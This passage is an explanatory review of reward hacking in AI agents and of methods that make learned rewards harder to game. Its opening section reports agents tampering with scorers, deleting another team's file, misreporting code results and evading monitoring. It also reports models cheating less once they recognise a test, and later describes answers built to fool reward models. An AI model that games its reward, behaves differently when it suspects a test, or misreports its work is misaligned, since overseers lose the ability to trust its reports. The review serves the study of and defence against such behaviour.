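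The safety company Gray Swan launched a public comparison, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in December 2026. It gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, for each of 20 models. The table combines four of its published rates with four that Faisal reports from the same test.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
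| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Cheating here includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. For example, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was using. The goals in these tasks don't come from a model of human preferences, so these rates don't measure how well RLHF works.

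Small differences between the rates mean little, since the confidence intervals are wide: Claude Opus 5.5's runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between the top and the bottom of the table is far too large to be chance. An average can hide cheating that is concentrated in one scenario. A model that cheated in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 0.8%.

An encouraging interpretation is that some developers have taught their models to cheat less. Newer models cheated less than older ones from the same company. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, over three times the rate for Opus 5.5, and all Gemini 4 models cheated far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private, so the models are unlikely to have learned the answers in training.

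The other reading is that models have become better at recognising tests. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a task designed to tempt models into cheating. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs with the ordinary prompt, but in only 7% when the prompt began "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour". The same sentence made little difference to its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

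A reward-seeker would behave like this if it believed that tests of behaviour reward honesty. But so might a model that is trying to follow instructions and takes the extra sentence as a hint that shortcuts are unwelcome. The two explanations are compatible. Without the extra sentence, Fable 5.2 still cheated less than Fable 5.1, though it may sometimes have recognised the test anyway. peralice calls the work, which took a couple of days, very tentative, and later withdrew a title that described the model as paranoid.

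How a model cheats can also affect its measured rate of cheating. Fable 5.2 appeared almost never to cheat on most tasks in a larger set. peralice at first thought the few recorded cases were grader errors, but then found that the model had misreported numbers used in its code. The model also exploited weaknesses in an ordinary programming benchmark. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) concludes that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways. If graders miss the subtler cases, measured rates could fall faster than actual cheating.

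Developers acknowledge the limits of their own tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers an earlier model than GPT-6.2 Astra, warns that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings. After a series of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had not indicated misalignment that severe.

Records of real use avoid some of the problems of artificial tests. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found serious misreporting of success and serious evasion of monitoring, each in about 2% of sessions. These figures can't be compared directly with Gray Swan's, because few real tasks are designed to tempt an agent.

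Researchers could decide between the two readings more directly by changing what a model believes about being tested. Højmark and colleagues suggest that their method could measure other traits that models might hide when they suspect a test. For example, researchers could teach one copy of a model that a certain kind of task is always a test, teach another copy that it never is, and compare how often the two cheat. Similar rates would support the encouraging reading. The experiment would work only if the models accepted the new beliefs, and Højmark and colleagues warn that future models may notice that the beliefs were planted.

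## What makes a learned reward harder to game?

A learned reward can be wrong because the reward model misjudges answers that people would judge correctly, or because it accurately predicts people's mistakes. Developers can address these errors when they collect feedback, build the reward model, interpret the objective or train the policy. They can also check for resulting problems after training.

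### Fresh comparisons

When a policy's answers have moved away from those that people compared, the most direct remedy is to collect comparisons of the new answers, refit the reward model and train the policy again. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of this on a 410-million-parameter policy, using labels from a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model.

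Refitting the reward model to the comparisons from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest ones, probably because the older comparisons still show which earlier tricks shouldn't be rewarded. Restarting the policy from its original version in each round was also safer, because policies that built on the previous round's training often failed to recover from early overoptimisation. For most methods the gains shrank after the third round, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

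New human comparisons can't correct a mistake that people keep making. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, policies and evaluators that adapt to each other often develop the same blind spots.

### Asking before acting

Feedback on current behaviour comes too late if the behaviour is dangerous. Leike and Reddy (2019), in *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours*, describe a method called ReQueST that asks people about imagined behaviour instead. It uses a model of the environment to generate four kinds of behaviour:

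- behaviour on which several reward models disagree, where a label is most informative
- behaviour with a very high predicted reward, which may expose reward hacking
- behaviour with a very low predicted reward, which may show unsafe situations
- behaviour unlike anything the user has rated so far.

The user rates each step, and the system refits its reward model. The system starts to act only when the user is satisfied with that model.

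In one test, a simulated agent had to reach a goal and avoid a trap. It started in one corner during training and in the opposite corner, near the trap, during testing. Agents trained with methods that learned from real behaviour found the goal at once and never learned about the trap, so they crashed in roughly 70% to 90% of test runs. With enough questions, ReQueST reduced the crash rate to 0%, and its agent reached the goal in about 60% to 80% of runs.

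These tests used simulated users. The method also needs an environment model that can generate examples of the relevant dangers, because users can't rate dangers they are never shown. For a chatbot, generating hypothetical answers is easy, but predicting how an answer will affect someone who follows it is much harder.

### Critiques that help raters

People can judge better when something points out what they have missed. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) found that critiques by language models were substantially less helpful than human ones, though larger models wrote better critiques. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained a GPT-4 model called CriticGPT to find errors in ChatGPT's code.

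Raters often can't tell whether a critique is right. Contractors therefore inserted subtle bugs into working answers, described the bugs, and then ranked critiques of the altered code. The researchers fitted a reward model to these rankings and used it to train the critic.

Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time for code with ChatGPT's own errors, and more than 80% of the time for code with inserted bugs. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per example, but they caught fewer of the inserted bugs than CriticGPT did. CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had called flawless.

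CriticGPT's main failure was inventing bugs. Longer critiques named more real problems but also more imaginary ones. Contractors who worked with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone, and reported fewer imaginary ones. A critic trained on people's ratings could also learn to write critiques that sound right but are wrong. The inserted bugs reduce this risk, because the contractor knows about at least one real error. These results don't show how much a policy improves when its raters use the critiques.

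### Several reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, an answer that fools one may not fool the others. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They combined the five scores by taking the mean, by taking the lowest, or by subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. The last two are pessimistic, because they lower the score when the models disagree. Suppose the five models score three answers as follows:

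| Answer | Scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Fools one model | 1, 1, 1, 1, 6 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Fools every model | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Both pessimistic scores rank the sound answer above the one that a single model overrates, but the mean doesn't. None of the three helps against the answer that every model overrates.

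Coste and colleagues took labels from a gold reward and, in some experiments, reversed a quarter of them to imitate disagreement among raters. When they picked the best of up to 12,500 answers, ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% with correct labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. The pessimistic scores showed no overoptimisation in this test, but the ensemble mean did when labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, pessimism reduced overoptimisation but eliminated it only with a small KL penalty.

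Results with human preferences were less encouraging. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained five language models from scratch and built several reward models on each. They used the reward models to choose among summaries of Reddit posts, then used a larger reward model to compare the chosen summaries with the starting policy's. Summaries chosen by a single reward model won 85.3% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble built on one language model and 90% for an ensemble built on five different ones.

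Policies still exploited errors that all the reward models shared. A policy trained to be helpful came to write about 50% of its answers as lists, although only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data were lists. Summaries doubled in length. Policies trained to be factually accurate instead wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains less that could be wrong.

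Pessimistic scoring also makes the missing constant matter again, because the lowest score depends on each reward model's overall level, which comparisons don't determine. Suppose one model scores two answers 3 and 2, and another scores them 101 and 105. The first model always gives the lowest score, so the second has no influence. Eisenstein and colleagues fixed this with a small penalty that keeps the sum of the two scores in each comparison near zero.

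Adding more reward models helps little if their errors are correlated. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use a standard formula for the number of independent models that an ensemble of *J* is worth, when all the errors are equally large and have an average correlation of ρ:

*J* / [1 + (*J* − 1) · ρ].

If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, five models are worth 1.67 independent ones and a hundred are worth 1.98. They also proved that, when errors follow a bell curve, picking the best of *K* answers can overstate quality by at most √(2 log *K*) times the spread of the ensemble's average error, apart from any constant offset for the prompt. Five independent models lower this limit by 55% compared with a single model, but five with a correlation of 0.5 lower it by only 23%.

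An error shared by every model in the ensemble doesn't show up as disagreement. If every model overrates confident answers by one point, the scores are exactly what they would be if confident answers really were one point better. Afrin and Shihab proved that telling these cases apart requires a measure of quality from outside the ensemble, or further assumptions.

### Training on answers that fool the model

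Developers can also search for a reward model's errors before a policy finds them. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) attacked three leading reward models by training a policy to write answers that the attacked model scores highly and another reward model scores very low. In 79% to 100% of the cases that people checked, depending on the model, the attacked model gave the higher score to an answer that people considered worse. One model gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation.

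The researchers then added about 1,000 of these answers to the training comparisons, each paired with an ordinary answer marked as better, and trained a new reward model. After two rounds, their attack no longer worked. Policies trained against the new reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as usual. In tests with a gold reward, their best performance was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was that performance declined later. The method took 672 hours of GPU time instead of 224, and adding more than about 1,000 examples made the policy worse, perhaps because the examples were too similar.

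No person labels the new comparisons, so the method relies on disagreement between reward models as a sign of a bad answer. Disagreement had a correlation of −0.70 with the gold score among the attack's answers but only −0.05 among ordinary answers, so a penalty on disagreement may mostly add noise while a policy is still close to its starting point. The search also misses any answer that fools both reward models.

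### Rubrics

Splitting a judgement into separate criteria makes it easier to see what a policy is rewarded for, but a policy can still exploit a judge that marks the criteria wrongly or a rubric that leaves something out. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied these two problems separately. They trained policies on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak or a strong language model as the judge. Three leading models then marked the same answers against the same rubrics. The table shows the share of a policy's new credit, gained since the previous check, that all three models rejected.

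| Judge in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (GPT-4o-mini) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong (gpt-oss-120b) | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The most common error was accepting an answer that met only one part of a two-part criterion. Both judges made the same kinds of error in similar proportions, but the weak judge made about seven times as many errors.

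A better judge did not make up for gaps in the rubric. After the policy was trained on medical questions with the strong judge, the three leading models preferred its answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they judged without it. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much wordier. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to including something, and less than 9% to being correct or avoiding something. A rubric can list the facts an answer should include, but not every false or irrelevant statement a policy might add.

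*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) randomly leaves out about 30% or 50% of the rubric's criteria at each training step, so a trick that satisfies one criterion raises the reward only some of the time. All answers to a prompt are scored on the same criteria, which keeps their scores comparable. When the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on the full science rubrics, its score from a stronger judge fell by 21.5 points from its peak, to about 46%. With half the criteria left out, it fell by 16.4 points, to about 53%.

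The peak scores were close, at 67.5% and 69.8%, so developers who stop training in time would gain much less from this method. It also works less well when criteria overlap. If three criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being left out, all three are left out together only 12.5% of the time. Leaving out similar criteria as a group improved the score further. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty criteria before training begins, and developers can combine the two approaches.

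### Treating the reward as evidence

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose that a system should treat a stated reward as evidence of what its designer wants, rather than as a definition of it. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that work well in the situations they have in mind:

P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β · *V*),

where *V* is the true value of the behaviour that the stated reward produces in the training environment, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards.

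Suppose a designer gives a robot −1 for each square of dirt it crosses and −3 for each square of grass. On the training map, the robot can cross four squares of dirt or two of grass, so it takes the dirt path and scores −4 instead of −6. The map contains no lava, and the designer never thought of it, so the stated reward for lava is 0.

The robot can infer something about the true penalty for grass from this. The dirt path is 2 points better than the shortcut if the penalty is 3 per square, and 2 points worse if it is 1. Suppose for simplicity that the designer in effect chose between these two paths, with β = 1. The designer would then state a reward that leads to the dirt path with probability 1/(1 + exp(−2)), or 88%, in the first case and 12% in the second. After seeing such a reward, a robot that had thought both cases equally likely is 88% confident that the penalty is 3.

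It learns nothing about lava. Whether a square of lava is worth −20, 0 or +20, the true value of the dirt path on the training map is −4, so all three possibilities remain as likely as before. On a new map, the direct route crosses one square of dirt and two of lava, while a detour crosses six squares of dirt:

| True value of a lava square | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | −41 | −6 |
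| 0 | −1 | −6 |
| +20 | +39 | −6 |
| Average | −1 | −6 |

A robot that takes the stated reward literally drives through the lava, and so does one that considers all three possibilities and maximises the average reward. Uncertainty protects the robot only if the robot is also cautious, for example by choosing the route with the better worst case, which is the detour.

In simulated grid worlds, cautious robots of this kind entered lava less often than ones that took the reward literally, even when the designer had not built a lava detector. Both kinds did worse when the reward relied on a terrain classifier, which could mistake lava for the target. Caution would also make the robot avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that it should ask the designer in such cases. In a follow-up, *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer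 writes a separate reward for each of several environments, and the robot infers one true reward from all of them.

These methods need a set of candidate rewards that includes something close to the true one, and such a set is hard to provide for a language model's answers. Pessimistic ensembles are a rough substitute. Their members' judgements match on the training comparisons but can differ on unfamiliar answers, much as the robot's three hypotheses differ only on lava.

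### Limiting the optimiser

Developers can leave the reward as it is and restrict how far the policy moves, though this works better with a better reward. In Coste and colleagues' experiments with noisy labels, a KL penalty of 0.01 was enough to prevent overoptimisation with a pessimistic ensemble, while a single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which was large enough to noticeably reduce performance. Aouad and colleagues recommend setting a KL budget from the number of comparisons, but this gives only a rough guide.

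A small KL divergence doesn't guarantee a small loss, because it measures how much probabilities change and not how much the change matters. Suppose a certain answer does 1,000 units of harm, and training raises its probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. The divergence is only 0.036, about a fifth of what it takes to pick the better of two answers, but the average loss is 9.9 units. In general,

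loss ≤ *R* · √(KL/2),

where *R* is the difference in value between the best and worst possible answers. In this example the limit is about 135 units. Once the divergence reaches 2, the limit equals *R* and guarantees nothing, and the policies that Stiennon and colleagues chose had moved much further than that. A KL limit is also weak protection when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed.

Other penalties increase more when rare answers become common. The χ² divergence, which limits the damage from an imperfectly correlated proxy, is 0.98 in this example, 27 times the KL divergence. A χ² penalty would therefore discourage the change much more, but it would also discourage making a rare, excellent answer common. According to *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), developers can combine restrictions on the policy with methods that make the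 reward model generalise better.

Early stopping requires a way to tell when quality has peaked. Yang and colleagues had a stronger judge mark the policy's answers every 20 steps. That judge costs at least 20 times as much as the one used in training, but it is affordable as an occasional check. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that needs no second judge. They let the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable the same answers were without it. This gap narrows as the policy learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. In four training runs, the gap was narrowest within 100 steps of the point where the leading models' rubric scores peaked. Under the weak judge, the training reward kept rising long after that point. But the signal follows rubric scores, so it can't show when the rubric has started to reward worse answers.

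### Tracing a behaviour to its cause

Developers notice some errors only in the finished model, and then have to find which reward signal caused them. OpenAI compared the rewards for answers with and without goblins and found that one signal favoured answers that mentioned them. The comparison did not show that this signal was the only cause of the model's habit of mentioning goblins.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied reward hacking with a known cause by adding a bonus to a judge's ordinary score whenever an answer had a certain feature, such as self-praise. They tried four features on each of two datasets, and the policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight cases. A policy rewarded for self-praise on medical questions scored 36.1 on a medical test, compared with 47.4 for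 one trained without the bonus and 42.8 for the untrained model.

Policies tended to exploit a feature sooner if good answers already had it. On the instruction-following dataset, successful answers early in training were slightly more likely than others to contain the rewarded words, and the policy began to exploit them at around step 116. Successful answers were less likely to contain self-praise, which began to rise sharply only around step 478. The pattern is tentative because there were so few runs, but it is a problem for audits, because a feature that accompanies good work is also hard to recognise as a fault. The researchers also built an AI agent that searches training logs for the start of such behaviour. They could check its answers against the known starting points. Developers can't do this in ordinary training, where several biases may act at once.

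### Errors in the model and errors in the feedback

Collecting more judgements from the evaluators whom OpenAI's robot hand fooled would have repeated their mistake, and every member of an ensemble would have learned it. The remedies differ most in how they deal with mistakes of this kind:

| Remedy | The reward model misjudges what people judge correctly | People keep making the same mistake |
|---|---|---|
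| Fresh comparisons | Corrects errors on the current policy's answers | No help |
| Hypothetical behaviour | Finds errors before the system acts | No help |
| Critiques | Help only through better labels | Can point out what people missed |
| Ensembles | Help where the models' errors differ | No help |
| Training on answers that fool the model | Corrects errors that a second model doesn't share | No help |
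| Rubrics | Make the reward easier to inspect | Help if a criterion covers the mistake |
| Inverse reward design | Adds caution in unfamiliar situations | Helps with things people forgot, not with things they misjudged |
| KL limits and early stopping | Limit the damage | Limit the damage |
| Audits | Can find the faulty signal | Can find it once somebody recognises the behaviour as bad |

Most of the evidence concerns errors in the reward model. Wolf et al. and Coste et al. both used a gold reward, which is correct by definition. Coste et al. also reversed some labels, but at random, so these errors didn't push the policy towards any particular trick. These experiments therefore can't show how well a method protects against mistakes that raters share.

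Correcting shared mistakes requires changing what raters can see or know, as the white lines in the robot's scene did and as critiques try to do. Developers could address both kinds of error by giving raters a critic and having them compare the current policy's answers, though none of these experiments tested that combination. They would also need to check the critic, because raters who trust it will repeat its mistakes.
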